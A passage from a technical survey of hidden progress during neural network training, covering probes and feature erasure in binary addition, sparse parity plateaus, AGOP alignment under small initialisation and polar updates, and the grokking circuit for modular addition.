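which is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. Suppose that a model knows y and c exactly but has no information about x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If y ⊕ c is 0, then s equals x, and if it is 1, then s is the opposite of x. Either way, s is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The carry depends only on lower positions, so it gives no hint about x. The best the model can do is to give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. This is also the loss of a model that knows nothing.

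Partial knowledge of all three bits hardly helps at first. If a model has each bit right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets s right with probability

1/2 + (2q − 1)³/2.

At q = 0.6 this is 50.4 percent, and the lowest possible loss is still 0.693 nats. It falls to 0.670 at q = 0.8, 0.556 at q = 0.9 and 0.133 at q = 0.99. Steady improvement in the three features would therefore produce a nearly level loss followed by a steep fall. The gain from any one feature also depends on the other two. If the model gets each operand bit right 60 percent of the time, raising its accuracy on the carry from 60 to 100 percent lowers the loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6923.

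Naidu and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, in which the tasks are all-or-nothing, so getting some of the carries right doesn't prevent errors in the output. They do not test it directly, for example by giving a model in its slow phase the missing operand bit to see whether the loss falls at once. Their results for 16-bit addition fit it, because the carry becomes readable during the slow phase, while the first operand becomes readable only when the loss falls.

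The explanation works less well for other tasks. In majority of majorities, every input bit is correlated with the answer, so a model that had only learned to count ones should do better than chance. Partial knowledge also helps in breadth-first search. Near the end of the traversal, the search has usually discovered every vertex, and the queue then contains exactly the vertices that are not yet in the answer. A model that tracks the queue can rule out all the others, and it can predict the last vertex with certainty. The loss declines gradually during the slow phase, as one would expect from such a model, so the queue is a poor example of progress that the loss doesn't reflect.

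Averaging the loss might also hide some progress on addition tasks. The answer to a 16-bit problem has 17 bits and an end marker. A model that predicts the marker with certainty and guesses all the bits has an average loss of 0.655 nats. If it masters one bit, the average falls to 0.616, a drop of about 6 percent, which would still count as flat under a 10 percent tolerance. In 64-bit addition, a model could master five bits and stay within the same tolerance. Naidu and colleagues plot the task loss as an average over the answer, and models tend to learn early positions first, so predictions of the first few bits may have begun to improve along with their features. Plotting the loss separately for each bit would show whether they did.

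### What a successful probe shows

A probe can partly predict the carry even in an untrained network, because the activations contain each bit of the sum as the model reads it. Beyond the first few positions, the carry out of a position is 1 about three times in four if the sum bit there is 0, and about one time in four if it is 1. The probe can therefore reach 75 percent accuracy and a loss of 0.56 nats, compared with 0.693 nats for predicting 0 and 1 with equal probability.

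Beating the random-weight baseline does not prove that the network has computed the carry. If the two operand bits at a position are equal, they determine the carry. If they differ, the carry out is the same as the carry in, which is then the opposite of the sum bit. Both cases reduce to one rule:

carry = 1 if x + y + (1 − z) is at least 2,

where x and y are the operand bits and z is the sum bit at that position. A linear probe can apply this rule itself, since it only has to add three bits and compare the total with a threshold. It would then recover the carry perfectly from a network that had merely copied x and y to the place where it reads z. Bringing the right bits together is still progress, but it is a smaller step than computing the carry. A probe for x ⊕ y would be more informative, because no linear probe can obtain an exclusive-or from separate copies of the two bits.

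Researchers use control tasks to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They train the same kind of probe on labels that carry no information about the input. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its real score and its control score. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies this method to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Its probes estimate how much of a task remains. The study widens the hidden layer of a nonlinear probe and compares the gain on the true labels with the gain on shuffled ones. If the gains are similar, the larger probe's improvement is weak evidence about the model.

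A control with shuffled labels would probably add little to the quiet-feature study. Its probes are linear, with at most 512 weights per binary feature, and the researchers tested them on problems not used for fitting, so memorizing random labels would not help. A more demanding control would be to probe for a function of the same inputs that addition never uses, such as the majority of three bits from unrelated positions. If this probe improved at the same time as the carry probe, the network might simply be retaining more of its input. Naidu and colleagues compare their probes with random weights but report no control of this kind.

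Refitting the probe at every checkpoint creates another ambiguity, because the probe adapts as the representation changes. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) instead applies the same random projections to every checkpoint, without fitting them to the property under study. Measured this way, alignment with the target rose during training on estimating surface orientation and filling in missing parts of images, but stayed near its initial level in image classification. The results from learned probes sometimes changed differently from those of the fixed projections. A rising probe score shows that a newly fitted readout can find the feature more easily, but the model's own later layers may not be able to read it at that point.

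Probe scores can also get worse while the model gets better. For many of the quiet features, the probe loss rises again at compute budgets beyond the transition, although it remains below the random baseline. An earlier version of the paper described this as features disappearing. In the published version, Naidu and colleagues suggest that models with large budgets may use alternative representations, which they did not investigate. A network that adds correctly must still account for carries in some form. It might compute and use them within a layer, while the probes read only each layer's output. A rising probe loss during training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is forgetting.

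### Erasing a feature

To test whether a model uses a feature, Naidu and colleagues erased it from the activations. If x now stands for the activation vector, and a probe has weights w and a constant b, the probe is undecided when w·x + b = 0. The researchers replaced x with the nearest vector that satisfies this condition:

x* = x − [(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²] w.

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1). The probe's output at x is 5, and ‖w‖² is 25, so x* = (2, 1) − 0.2 × (3, 4) = (1.4, 0.2). The probe's output at x* is zero, so it assigns each label a probability of one half. Erasing a feature changes the activation only in the direction of w.

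The researchers did this at every relevant token position and compared the effect with that of erasing random directions, averaged over 32 trials. The table combines the published accuracy differences with losses from the appendix of Naidu and colleagues' paper.

| Task and input size | Feature erased | Change in accuracy compared with a random direction (percentage points) | Loss before (nats) | Loss after (nats) |
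|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.029 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.046 |
| Addition, 16 bits | First operand | 0.00 | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition, 32 bits | First operand | −92.7 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.757 |
| Addition, 64 bits | First operand | −6.40 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 |
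| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | First operand | −0.05 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Previous number is negative | −4.14 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 vertices | Queue | −43.6 | 0.001 | 0.130 |

Erasing the carry lowers accuracy sharply, but the losses suggest a more limited effect. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least 0.693 nats, so at a loss of 0.031 the model can get at most 4.5 percent of the tokens wrong when it sees the correct preceding bits. This is consistent with the large drops in accuracy if a sum counts as wrong whenever any of its bits is wrong. A model that could only guess each carry from the preceding sum bit would have a loss of about 0.5 nats. The loss after the erasure is less than a tenth of that, so most of the information about the carry must still reach the output by other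 routes. For example, the model may store the carry in several directions, or may have used it before the layer where the researchers erased it.

Erasure can also miss a feature. A model must use the first operand bit to add correctly, yet erasing it at 16 bits had no effect, which shows only that the model did not depend on that direction at that layer. At 32 bits, erasing the operand made the predictions slightly worse than coin flips, while at 64 bits performance fell by only 6.4 points. Naidu and colleagues do not explain why the effect varies so much with input size.

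Random directions are also a fairly weak control. They may capture little of the variation in the activations, whereas a probe's direction may carry useful information besides the feature. Erasing directions along which the activations vary equally, or directions that encode an irrelevant property of the input, would make it clearer whether the damage comes from losing the feature itself.

The timing of the ablations matters most for the claim about hidden progress. Naidu and colleagues do not name the checkpoints they used, but before the erasure the models were 100 percent accurate on addition and 76.8 percent accurate on multiplication. The ablations show that models rely on these directions once they can do the task, but not that they used the features during the slow phase, or that the early version of a feature is the one they later relied on. A network could develop a readable carry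 early, make no use of it, and replace it with another version when the loss falls. The later rise in probe loss makes this possibility harder to dismiss. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) draws the same distinction between features a network has acquired and a predictor that already uses them.

Running the same ablation during the slow phase would be inconclusive, because accuracy is already near chance and has little room to fall. Applying a probe fitted early in training to later checkpoints, without refitting it, would be a partial check that shows whether the feature stays in the same direction. A better test would be to suppress the carry throughout the slow phase and see whether the loss falls later than usual.

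### Intervening during training

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, ran a similar experiment on a different task to test whether an internal change during a plateau affects when the loss falls. It is not a replication of the quiet-feature study, which Naidu and colleagues first posted the month before. Their main model has one layer and reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. Its first output should copy the first number, and every later output should be the sum of two neighboring numbers modulo 17. Each training step uses 256 new sequences, so the training and held-out losses are practically the same.

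As in binary addition, half of the calculation is of little use without the other half. A model that knows only one of the two numbers can rule out just one of the 17 possible answers, because the other number is never zero. Its loss on that output can therefore fall only from about 2.83 to 2.77 nats.

The model has to learn which positions contain the relevant numbers. A transformer selects positions through attention, which gives each earlier position a score that determines how much information the model takes from it. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention, in absolute value, that fell on the positions needed for each output. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved.

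The researchers then multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions during training. Multiplying them by 10 from the start made the loss fall sooner, and multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. In another experiment, they took the attention and embedding weights from a finished model, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The plateau essentially disappeared. It did not disappear when they started with the finished model's embeddings alone, or with its other main component, the feed-forward layer.

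Unlike the ablations of accurate models, these interventions support a causal claim about the plateau itself. They show that slow learning of attention was the main obstacle in this model. However, multiplying the correct scores by 10 gives the later layers a much clearer signal than ordinary training does, so the size of the speed-up does not show how much the small natural increase during the plateau contributed.

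Some of the progress was also visible in the outputs. The model learned to copy the first number early in the plateau, while its accuracy on the sums remained poor. Gopalani and Hu found similar partial solutions in other tasks, including the final carry in multi-digit addition. Measuring the loss separately at each output position would have revealed this progress without access to the model's internals, but it would not have revealed the improving attention on the sums.

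Both studies depend on knowing the solution in advance. Naidu and colleagues had to decide which intermediate values to look for, and Gopalani and Hu had to know which positions the model should attend to. If a probe fails, the model may lack the feature, or it may be using an algorithm that the researchers did not consider. POLCA, the loss-splitting method that separated digits with carries, forms its groups without this knowledge, but someone still has to work out what each group represents. Nobody can write down the intermediate steps for most of what a language model learns from ordinary text, so probes on language-model checkpoints usually test for simpler properties.

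Some signs of a plateau can be measured without knowing the algorithm. After about 50 training steps, roughly 80 percent of outputs in Gopalani and Hu's model were followed by an identical one, and this repetition decreased as attention improved. They found similar repetition early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. Repetition can indicate that a model is at an early stage of learning, but not which skill it is about to acquire.

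## Proofs that features can improve while the loss stays level

In the experiments on addition and graph search, features improved before the loss fell, but those results cover only the runs that the researchers measured. For a few simplified networks, researchers have explained why this happens and, in some cases, proved that it must happen.

### Sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies sparse parity, the kind of task that Michaud and colleagues later combined into their mixture of 500. Each input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of those bits, so it is −1 if an odd number of them are −1. The k positions are the same in every example, and the network has to discover them. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. The sum bit in binary addition is also a parity of three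 bits, but its relevant bits are always in the same place relative to the answer.

As in binary addition, finding only some of the relevant bits does not lower the loss. If the label is y = x₁x₂x₃, a network that has found only the first two positions is still right just half the time. A guess of x₁x₂x₇ does no better, because it equals the label only when x₃ and x₇ have the same sign. The product of the bits in any wrong set of positions matches the label exactly half the time, however many of those positions are correct, so the lowest cross-entropy loss it allows is still ln 2.

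A learner that tries different sets therefore can't tell from the accuracy whether it is getting closer. A few dozen examples are enough to identify the right set, but methods that use only noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent usually does, need on the order of n^k computational steps to find it.

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks solve the task in about that many steps when n and k are small. They tested 15 configurations, including two-layer networks and single neurons with oscillating outputs, on inputs of 10 to 30 bits with 2 to 4 relevant positions. For every combination of configuration, batch size, initialization and loss function, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100 percent accuracy at some learning rate. Each step used new examples, so the training loss was also a held-out loss. In most configurations, loss and accuracy stayed level for a long time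 and then changed abruptly.

### How the relevant weights grow

The gradient provides a hint that the accuracy doesn't. One example is a single neuron whose weights all start at 1 and which outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the loss is minus the label y times the output (the correlation loss), one training example changes weight i by an amount proportional to y·xᵢ when the neuron is active, and doesn't change it otherwise.

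Suppose only two bits matter, so y = x₁x₂. The push on the first weight is y·x₁ = x₂, because x₁² is 1. When the neuron is active, most of the bits are +1, so x₂ is slightly more likely to be +1 than −1 and the average push is upwards. The push on an irrelevant weight, such as the seventh, is x₁x₂x₇. A product of three bits is much less correlated with the majority than a single bit is. For n = 51, the average push is 0.056 for each relevant weight and −0.001 for each irrelevant one.

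The same holds for larger sets of relevant bits. The push on a relevant weight depends on a product of k − 1 bits and the push on an irrelevant weight on a product of k + 1 bits, and the majority is less correlated with the longer product. This difference in correlation, which Barak and colleagues call a Fourier gap, shrinks quickly as k grows. With four relevant bits out of 51, the average push on a relevant weight is only 0.0011, while a single example contributes +1, −1 or 0. The average exceeds its standard error only after about 380,000 examples, compared with about 160 when k is 2.

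Those examples don't have to be in one batch, because the weights accumulate updates from one step to the next. To a first approximation, each weight follows a random walk with a small drift. After t steps, the movement from drift is proportional to t and the movement from noise to √t, so the drift eventually exceeds the noise. In the plotted runs, the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the others. The approximation treats the gradient as fixed, although it changes as the weights move. Barak and colleagues measured the gap during training in one kind of neuron and found that it tended to widen, which their theory does not explain.

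They also analyze an idealized network in which the timing can be calculated exactly. The input bits are divided into k equal blocks, each with one relevant bit. The network computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums together. On average, only the relevant weights receive any push, and the push on each is the product of the other relevant weights. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights follow

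dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t),

while the other weights stay at 1. Each relevant weight speeds up the growth of the others. But v has to compete with the random sum of all the other bits in its block, which has a typical size of 10 if a block contains 100 bits. The table gives the resulting accuracy for three blocks of that size.

| Share of the total time | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
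| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |

Barak and colleagues prove that, for three or more blocks, the share of time that such a network spends with an error above 49 percent approaches 100 percent as the blocks get longer. This theorem is about the error rate, not the loss that the network minimizes. In the example, the average correlation loss is −v³, which has already fallen from −1 to −8 at the halfway point. Their theorem for ordinary two-layer networks uses hinge loss, another classification loss, and guarantees that training succeeds, but it does not establish a plateau. It also requires batches so large that the relevant positions can be identified from a single step. The evidence for long plateaus in the loss of ordinary networks is experimental.

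### A progress measure for parity

Barak and colleagues propose a single number that reveals the hidden progress, the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

ρ(t) = max |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|, taken over all weights i.

For a neuron that is learning the parity, ρ grows steadily during the plateau. Weights that moved at random would also drift from their starting values, so a large ρ is little evidence of learning on its own. It has to be compared with ρ in a run on random labels, where there is nothing to learn. The two curves differ clearly well before the loss falls.

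This is evidence against the idea that training is a memoryless random search, in which the chance of finding the answer is the same at every step. If it were, the current weights could not predict how much longer training would take. The finishing times don't fit such a search either, because it is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, but in a million runs no network finished much sooner than was typical. Runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they saw different examples, and making the network very wide did not shorten training the way adding independent guessers would shorten a random search.

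The measure doesn't prove more than this. Barak and colleagues point out that a program that checks every set in a fixed order also has a progress measure, the number of sets checked, although it learns nothing about the answer until the end. The growth of the relevant weights is stronger evidence for gradual learning, but plotting it requires knowing which bits are relevant.

Whether the error plateaus depends on the architecture and the batch size as well as the task. In two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons, each of which raises its input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the start of training when the batches were large.

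### Separating direction from size

A network can also have the right features but produce outputs too small to reduce the loss much. Suppose a network should output y, where y² averages 1, but outputs 0.01y. Its squared loss is (1 − 0.01)², or about 0.98, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. Only the scale of the output is wrong, so multiplying the output layer by 100 would bring the loss to zero.

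Kumar proves that this separation between shape and size can arise in ordinary training. The inputs are vectors of d independent Gaussian numbers. The target function, or "teacher", depends on only r input directions, which span the target subspace. In the simplest case, the target is a sum of cubic functions of the form (t³ − 3t)/√6, one for each direction. The network has two layers with ReLU neurons (zero for negative inputs, the input itself for positive ones) or a "leaky" variant. Gradient descent trains all parameters at once on the exact average loss over all possible inputs, so training and held-out loss are the same.

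To find out which directions the network has learned, Kumar uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. The gradient of the output f with respect to the input x is a vector that shows how the output responds to a small change in each input coordinate. The AGOP is the d × d matrix

G = average over x of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ.

The leading eigenvectors of the AGOP matrix G are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive on average. For example, if f(x) = 0.01x₁, the only nonzero entry of G is the top-left one, which is 0.0001, and the leading eigenvector points along x₁. Multiplying f by a nonzero constant rescales the eigenvalues of G but leaves its eigenvectors unchanged, so the AGOP can show which input directions a function depends on even while its output is negligible.

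Alignment measures how closely the span of the top r eigenvectors matches the target subspace. Let P be the projection onto that span, and let the columns of U be the r target directions. The eigenvalues of UᵀPU are the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Kumar's main score is the smallest of these eigenvalues, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if the network has not learned one of the target directions at all. The average would be more lenient, because a network that had learned one of two target directions and nothing of the other would score 0.5 instead of 0.

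The AGOP depends on the output layer as well as the hidden neurons, so alignment could rise without any improvement in the hidden features. Kumar therefore also refits the output layer to the frozen hidden neurons at each checkpoint. The error of this refitted readout is

R = the minimum over v of the average of (y − Σ vⱼφⱼ(x))²,

where φⱼ is the output of neuron j divided by the length of its weight vector, including the bias. This scaling removes any advantage from neurons simply having grown. For ReLU networks, v also has to satisfy √(Σvⱼ²) ≤ 32 and Σ|vⱼ| ≤ 64√r at every checkpoint. Without such caps, a readout could use enormous coefficients to magnify tiny differences between neurons, and an untrained network might seem to contain features that no reasonable output layer could use.

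### Kumar's guarantees

The theorem says that, with high probability over the random starting weights, four things happen in the same run:

- The loss stays close to 1, its starting value, throughout a window fixed in advance. The tolerance can be as small as one likes.
- At a checkpoint inside this window, the minimum alignment is at least 1/2 higher than at the start.
- At the same checkpoint, the error of the refitted readout is lower than at the start by more than 0.399.
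- The network's own loss later falls below every value it took in the window.

At that checkpoint, a new output layer could account for about 40 percent of the target's variance, while the trained one accounts for almost none.

The proof relies on very small starting weights. Multiplying every parameter of a two-layer network by a factor multiplies its output by the square of that factor. If the parameters start near 0.0001, they can grow a hundredfold and turn towards the target directions while the output is still only around 0.0001. The initial refit error is near 1 because the cubic target has no linear or quadratic part. A neuron's correlation with the target is limited by the cube of the overlap between the neuron's direction and the target subspace, so an overlap of 0.1 gives a correlation of at most about 0.001.

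The theorem's conditions are far from those met in practice. In the simplest case, with one target direction and a success probability of about 91 percent, Kumar's formulas require roughly 4.7 million input dimensions. The guaranteed later fall in the loss is also tiny, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the starting loss. Kumar describes the conditions as sufficient and not as a guide to practical sizes. The theorem proves that the separation can occur under ordinary gradient descent, but it doesn't show how common or how large it is. Kumar developed the long proof with the help of AI tools and notes that it has been checked but not formally verified.

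The effect is much larger in experiments on networks far too small for the theorem to cover. Kumar trained networks with 16 inputs and 32 hidden neurons on 21 targets, from 50 random starts each. One target was proportional to SiLU(x₁)·x₂, where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. By update 200, the mean alignment had risen from 0.028 to 0.986 and the mean refit error had fallen from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss was still near 1. After 20,000 updates, the network's own error averaged 0.023. A linear term in x₂ makes up about 12 percent of this target's variance, so learning that term alone could not explain the fall in refit error.

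Over the plateau, refit error fell by 0.82 for one target and by 0.13 for another, but rose by 0.02 for a target built from absolute values. In a follow-up with 64 inputs, Kumar trained networks on sums of SiLU, ReLU or sine functions. Average alignment rose by about 0.5 before the loss left its plateau, but in two of the four cases the minimum alignment barely changed, so the network had not yet learned one of the two directions. Most of the small decrease in loss during these plateaus came from the average and linear parts of the target, so the improvement in the refit may not reflect the more complex parts.

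Kumar proves a weaker result for SwiGLU, a gated layer that many language models use. In the limit of small starting weights, the leading direction of the AGOP turns towards the target subspace while the loss hardly changes. For a cubic target with a single direction, the refit error also falls. However, the refit's coefficients are not capped and may grow without limit as the starting weights approach zero. It is not known whether SwiGLU networks recover every target direction during the plateau, or whether their own loss later falls.

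### When the optimizer holds up the loss

This kind of plateau can have causes other than small outputs. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, by the same author, examines an update rule that keeps the loss from settling. The rule is an exact version of Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices. If the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition AΣBᵀ, the rule moves the weights along ABᵀ. This "polar" update sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the step length depends on the gradient's rank, not its size. Polar steps therefore don't shrink near a minimum as ordinary gradient steps do.

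A regression with two weights shows the consequences. Let z₁ and z₂ be the errors in the weights, and let the loss be

L = z₁² + 0.001z₂².

For a single column of weights, the polar update is a step of fixed length in the direction of steepest descent. With a length of 0.3, z₁ eventually jumps between about 0.15 and −0.15, which contributes 0.0225 to the loss indefinitely. z₂ shrinks by 0.2 percent per step, so it takes about 350 steps to halve from a starting value of 1. As z₂ disappears, the second weight goes from completely wrong to right, but the loss falls only from 0.0235 to 0.0225. That change is well within a 10 percent tolerance, so the curve looks flat. Plain gradient descent with a suitable step size would bring the loss to zero on the same problem, so the optimizer causes this plateau. The plateau's height is proportional to the square of the polar update's step length.

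Networks with one hidden layer behaved similarly in all 33 configurations tested. The loss alternated between a higher and a lower value on successive steps, so the study tracks the average of each consecutive pair. This average stayed nearly level or rose for thousands of steps. In 29 configurations, the minimum alignment was still increasing in the second half of training. In three of those 29, all with 16 or more target directions, it ended below 0.2, so the network had not properly learned the weakest direction.

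For the six clearest ReLU configurations, the study projected the hidden weights onto the network's own leading AGOP directions and fitted a new output layer. The training loss was 5 to 11 times as high as the loss after this refit. Because the projection also changes the hidden features, the gap isn't due to the output layer alone.

### Freezing the deeper layers

The study also tested how freezing layers affects the plateau in deeper networks. In networks of 4 to 24 layers, it froze every layer after the first, which continued to take polar steps. The average loss stayed within 5 percent of its earlier level in almost every run, while the minimum alignment rose by 0.38 to 0.53. When the deeper layers of eight-layer networks were also trained, with smaller steps than the first layer, the loss fell by 8 to 14 percent over the same period. Freezing the deeper layers halfway through a run caused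 the loss to level off, and it began to fall when they were unfrozen. Alignment kept rising in both cases.

Because the researcher changes only which layers train, this is causal evidence that the loss and the alignment can be controlled separately. Unfreezing only the second layer ended the plateau, but unfreezing only the one next to the output did not. The differences in loss are modest, though. When the deeper layers trained with the same step size as the first, the loss fell by a median of 4.7 percent, which would be within the tolerance used for the frozen networks.

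Better alignment also did not always mean much better features. In separate runs with 6 to 16 layers, where the deeper layers trained very slowly, the minimum alignment rose by 0.38 to 0.52, but the held-out error of a refitted output layer fell by only about 5 to 7 percent. One possible reason is that alignment depends on the ranking of directions and not on how strongly the output responds to them. For example, if a network with 402 input directions is 1 percent more sensitive (measured by the AGOP's eigenvalues) to each of the two target directions than to each of the others, its alignment is a perfect 1, although the target directions account for only about 0.5 percent of its total sensitivity.

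The same limitation applies to the study's theorem for infinitely wide ReLU networks with a small, fixed output layer. Under this theorem, the top AGOP directions match the target subspace exactly while the loss is within 1 percent of its starting value. The loss later falls by at least 3 percent of the target's variance, far more than in Kumar's other theorem. But the theorem guarantees only a positive gap of unspecified size between the target directions and the rest, and it does not cover a refitted readout.

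It is unclear how much of this applies to Muon as developers use it. They normally add momentum, which averages recent gradients, and approximate the polar update with a few matrix multiplications. In the deeper networks, the tested momentum settings and the usual approximation each disrupted the pattern of flat loss and rising alignment, but a more accurate approximation preserved it. Results for transformers and image networks are still limited.

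### What carries over to cross-entropy

The argument that a partial guess at a parity doesn't lower the loss doesn't depend on which loss function is used. The gradient argument also applies to cross-entropy at the start of training. For labels y of ±1 and an output f, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and its slope with respect to f is close to −y/2 when f is small. The slope of the correlation loss is −y, so both losses push the weights in the same direction at first. Barak and colleagues also tested cross-entropy, and in small experiments it seemed interchangeable with the other losses, although their published training curves use hinge loss.

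Good features can also have little effect on cross-entropy when the network's outputs are small, because logits close to zero give nearly equal probabilities whatever directions the network has learned. In classification, accuracy often reveals this progress, since the correct class can rank first by a tiny margin. Progress on sparse parity is harder to monitor because accuracy is flat too.

Both 2026 studies prove their guarantees about alignment and refitting only for squared loss. Their proofs also assume Gaussian inputs, exact averages over all inputs, and either the special update rule or very small starting weights or outputs. Theorems about cross-entropy do exist for modular addition, and the next section covers them. The two studies also don't address the plateaus that language model developers usually worry about. Except for the floor created by polar updates, the plateaus in their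 theorems occur at the very start of training, when the network does no better than a constant guess. A language model leaves that level almost immediately by learning which tokens are common.

The refitted readout is easier to apply to language models than alignment, because it requires only the correct answers. Alignment requires a known target subspace, which nobody has for natural text. One could still compute an AGOP with respect to a language model's token embeddings and track it between checkpoints, but without a target there would be no way to tell whether a change was an improvement. Refitting a language model's readout would also require separate data for fitting and testing, because an output layer that maps 2,048 numbers to 50,304 tokens has about 103 million weights and could overfit. Kumar avoids this problem by calculating exact averages, which is impossible for text.

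Barak and colleagues leave open whether real tasks, such as language or programming, contain subtasks that resemble sparse parity. A model could be at chance on such a subtask, with the relevant weights slowly growing, while the aggregate loss fell as the model learned other things. Splitting the loss by subtask would then show a plateau followed by a sudden drop, but would not help predict when the drop would come.

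## Learning that continues after the training data are fitted

The theorems on parity and teacher networks concern plateaus at the start of training, but features can also improve after a network has learned to answer every training example correctly. In grokking, this continued learning raises accuracy on held-out data late in training.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They represented each number as an unrelated symbol, which gave the network no information about its size or order. In their best-known example, a transformer with about 400,000 parameters learned division from half of the 9,312 possible equations. Its training accuracy was close to 100 percent in under 1,000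 steps. Its accuracy on held-out equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level, or about 110,000 passes through the training equations at the researchers' usual batch size.

During this delay, the held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, presumably because the network grew more confident in its wrong answers, and only then began to fall. A developer watching that curve would have diagnosed overfitting and stopped the run.

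The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations, when the training set contained 25 to 30 percent of the entries, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. Going from 30 to 25 percent would therefore multiply the median time by about five to eight. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rise at about the same time.

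### A circuit that forms before held-out accuracy rises

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes once it has grokked. Their main model was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, with one update per epoch and strong weight decay.

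The network turns addition into rotation. It represents the input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. It does the same for b. The middle layers then combine the coordinates with the standard identities for adding angles, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.

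A single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The main model adds the cosines of five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.6, because the five cosines peak together only at the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by changing the trained network. Keeping only the five key frequencies in the logits reduced the loss by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions in the neuron activations that carry the sines and cosines to the output raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats of a uniform guess.

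They then used the key frequencies to define two progress measures for earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the logits that depend on a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant, to measure how well the network would do with the new circuit alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and evaluated the rest on the training data, to measure how well the network would do by memorization alone.

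| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Level |

The training loss falls during memorization and stays flat during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. During circuit formation, the network gradually replaces its memorized answers with the general method, even on the training pairs, but neither ordinary loss curve shows this change. Held-out accuracy rises only during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise that the memorizing part of the network adds to the logits for held-out pairs, which the general circuit can't outweigh until weight decay has removed most of it.

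This progress is therefore present in the network's outputs, whereas the quiet features in binary addition were readable only from internal activations. Filtering the logits reveals it, but the filter depends on key frequencies that nobody knows during training. Nanda and colleagues took them from the finished network, and they can differ between runs. They also note that their measures are specific to this task and can't predict when held-out accuracy will rise. The restricted loss doesn't fully carry over even to subtraction. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that it is much higher than the ordinary loss there, because the network also depends on frequencies outside the key set.

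### Keeping cross-entropy level above zero

Nanda and colleagues do not specify numerically how much a curve can vary and still count as flat. Their training loss was also close to zero during circuit formation, so it had little room to fall. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan examined whether features and held-out accuracy can improve while the training cross-entropy stays level at a value clearly above zero.

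A model can keep learning without its loss falling because a correct answer can come with any degree of confidence. Suppose there are 31 possible answers and the correct logit exceeds each of the others by 2.18. The loss is then 1.48 nats. Halving all the logits raises the loss to 2.41 nats without changing any of the model's answers. Better features tend to widen the gaps between the correct logit and the others, while weight decay tends to shrink them, and the loss can stay level if the two effects roughly balance.

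In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiments, the updates also keep the weights moving. The hidden layer takes polar steps, as in Kumar's study of flat regression losses, and the output layer follows its gradient. Both steps have a fixed length, however small the gradient is. The training uses weight decay but no momentum.

They define the Fourier fraction to track the hidden features. For each hidden neuron, they compute its activation on all p² pairs of inputs, subtract the mean, and average over all pairs with the same value of a + b modulo p. This leaves only the part of the activation that depends on a + b modulo p. The Fourier fraction is the sum of squares of this part, over all neurons and pairs, divided by the sum of squares of the mean-subtracted activations before averaging. It is 1 if every neuron responds only to a + b modulo p, and 0 if no neuron's average response depends on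 it.

Even a good solution can have a fraction well below 1. Consider a neuron that squares the sum of two waves:

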